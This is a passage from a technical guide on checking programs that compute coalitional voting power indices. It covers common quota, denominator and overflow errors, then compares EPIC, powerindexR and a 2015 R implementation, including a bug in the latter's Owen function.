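Checking that the Owen indices add up to 1 does not catch a wrong quota, because the program then correctly solves a different game, whose indices also add up to 1. This error can happen when someone enters 5 for "more than 5 votes", which should be 6. The best protection is to work out by hand whether a few coalitions with vote totals close to the quota should win, and compare the answers with the program's.

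A quota that is one too low can leave the indices unchanged. If the user enters a quota of 0 and the total weight W is even, POWIC uses W/2, so a tie is enough to win, while a simple majority needs W/2 + 1. These are mirror-image quotas, so every index is the same under both. A test for a quota that is one too low therefore needs an odd total or a quota above a simple majority.

### The wrong denominator

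The number of cases for a member of bloc k is 2^(m+p_k−2), but it is easy to use 2^(n−1), the number for the plain Banzhaf index, by mistake. In the second test game, both formulas give 16 for members of the middle bloc, so the mistake does not affect their index. Voters 1 and 5 each have two swings in four cases, so the mistake changes their index from 2/4 = 1/2 to 2/16 = 1/8.

The tests with extreme coalition structures cannot reveal this mistake. If every voter is alone, m = n and p_k = 1. If all voters are in one bloc, m = 1 and p_k = n. In both cases m + p_k − 2 equals n − 1, so the two denominators are the same. At least one test game must therefore have several blocs of different sizes.

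Dividing by 2^n, as Kakimura and Terai do for the plain index, is easier to notice because a voter who decides every question alone would have an index of 1/2 instead of 1.

Percentages calculated from swing counts can be misleading when there are blocs. In the second test game, the five voters have 2, 4, 4, 4 and 2 swings, so voter 1 has 1/8 of all swings and voter 2 has 1/4. But voter 1 has 2/7 of the total Banzhaf–Owen power and voter 2 has only 1/7. The order reverses because the number of cases differs between blocs. Without blocs, the two percentages are always the same, so a program that normalizes the swings can still be correct for the plain index.

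### Numbers that are too large

Factorials can overflow even in moderately sized committees, because 20! is the largest that fits in a 64-bit integer. Suppose there are 21 voters with one vote each, a quota of 11 and a single bloc. Each voter's Owen index is 20!/21!, or 1/21. With signed integers, 21! typically wraps around to about −4.2 · 10^18, and each index becomes −0.57. With unsigned integers, it wraps around to about 1.4 · 10^19, and each index becomes 0.17. A check for negative values would miss the unsigned error, but a check of the sum would catch it, because the indices add up to 3.6 instead of 1.

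Overflow in the tables is often less serious. Unsigned 64-bit addition and subtraction remain correct modulo 2^64 even after an overflow. The computed number of swings is therefore correct if the true number is below 2^64, as it always is for the Banzhaf–Owen index when m + p_k is at most 65. This guarantee fails if the program divides or compares overflowed numbers.

Floating-point numbers do not wrap around, but they lose their last digits, and removing a voter can make this visible. Suppose one voter has 30 votes, 60 others have one vote each, and a proposal needs all 90. The voter with 30 votes has exactly one swing, the coalition of all 60 others. In the complete table, the entry for weight 60 also includes the coalitions of this voter with 30 of the others, so it should be

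118,264,581,564,861,424 + 1

Standard floating-point numbers have 53 binary digits, and at this size they can only represent multiples of 16, so the 1 is lost to rounding. When the program removes the voter by subtracting the larger number, it counts no swings and gives the voter zero power, even though the voter has a veto.

An extreme quota is a good test for large committees because it gives a simple formula for every index. With a quota of W, each voter with a positive weight has exactly one swing, the coalition of all the others. With a quota of 1, the only swing is the empty coalition. In both cases, the indices of a voter in bloc k are

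- 1/2^(m+p_k−2) for Banzhaf–Owen,
- 1/(2^(m−1) · p_k) for symmetric coalitional Banzhaf, and
- 1/(m · p_k) for Owen.

A program that counts from below should use W for this test, and one that counts from above should use 1. This makes the table as long as possible, so the program has to handle its largest numbers.

### Available software

Three published programs compute at least two of the bloc indices.

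| | EPIC | powerindexR | R code from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf–Owen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetric coalitional Banzhaf | Yes | No | No |
| Owen | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an error for some committees of two blocs |
| How to enter blocs | One line of weights per bloc | A bloc number for each voter | A list of members for each bloc |
| Overlapping blocs | No | No | Yes |
| Upkeep | Unclear | Maintained | Appendix to a paper |

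EPIC, the C++ program by Staudacher and colleagues, is the only one of the three that covers all three indices, and it can handle thousands of voters. It stores small counts as 64-bit integers. For larger counts, it uses either remainders or GMP, a widely used library for integers of any length. By default, it switches to GMP when it would need remainders for more than four divisors. The results are therefore exact. EPIC also converts decimal weights to whole numbers without changing the game.

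EPIC rejects negative weights and quotas of half the votes or less. For a quota q that low, one can enter W − q + 1 instead, which gives the same indices. The input file contains only weights, so the program cannot detect a voter who is missing or in the wrong bloc. The code for the bloc indices dates from 2021, and it is unclear whether anyone still maintains it. Staudacher and colleagues published the code together with test committees that have blocs.

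The package powerindexR is easier to use for anyone who already works in R. Its manual, *Measuring the Power in Voting Systems* (Armijos-Toro, Alonso-Meijide and colleagues, 2024), describes a "partition" argument that turns the Banzhaf index into Banzhaf–Owen and the Shapley–Shubik index into Owen. Its example is the game [30; 28, 16, 5, 4, 3, 3] with the partition 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, so voters 2, 4 and 6 form one bloc and voters 3 and 5 another. The manual prints the commands without the results, which should be as follows.

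| Voter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 28 | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Banzhaf–Owen | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Owen | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/6 | 1/9 | 1/6 | 1/9 |

The package is still active. CRAN (2026), the main archive for R packages, listed 13 successful checks and no failures for it in April 2026. Armijos-Toro and colleagues have also released version 1.7 since the manual for version 1.6.

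The R code that Rodríguez-Veiga and colleagues published in 2015 is mainly useful for overlapping blocs in small committees, since it lists every combination. Its Owen function also wrongly returns 0 for both voters in the simple game [2; 1, 1] with two one-member blocs, where each voter should have an index of 1/2.

The error comes from R's "combn" function, which treats a single number 2 as the list 1, 2. The code marks fellow members with 1 and other blocs with 2. When a voter is alone in its bloc and there is only one other bloc, the code therefore treats that bloc as a fellow member and does not count the swing. The function for the Banzhaf–Owen index does not use these marks in its result and correctly gives 1/2. The test with one-member blocs reveals the error only if it includes a committee of two voters.

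EPIC is the best choice for most purposes, and powerindexR can independently check the Banzhaf–Owen and Owen indices on a small committee. Neither R program can check the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index, so a short listing program is worth writing for it.
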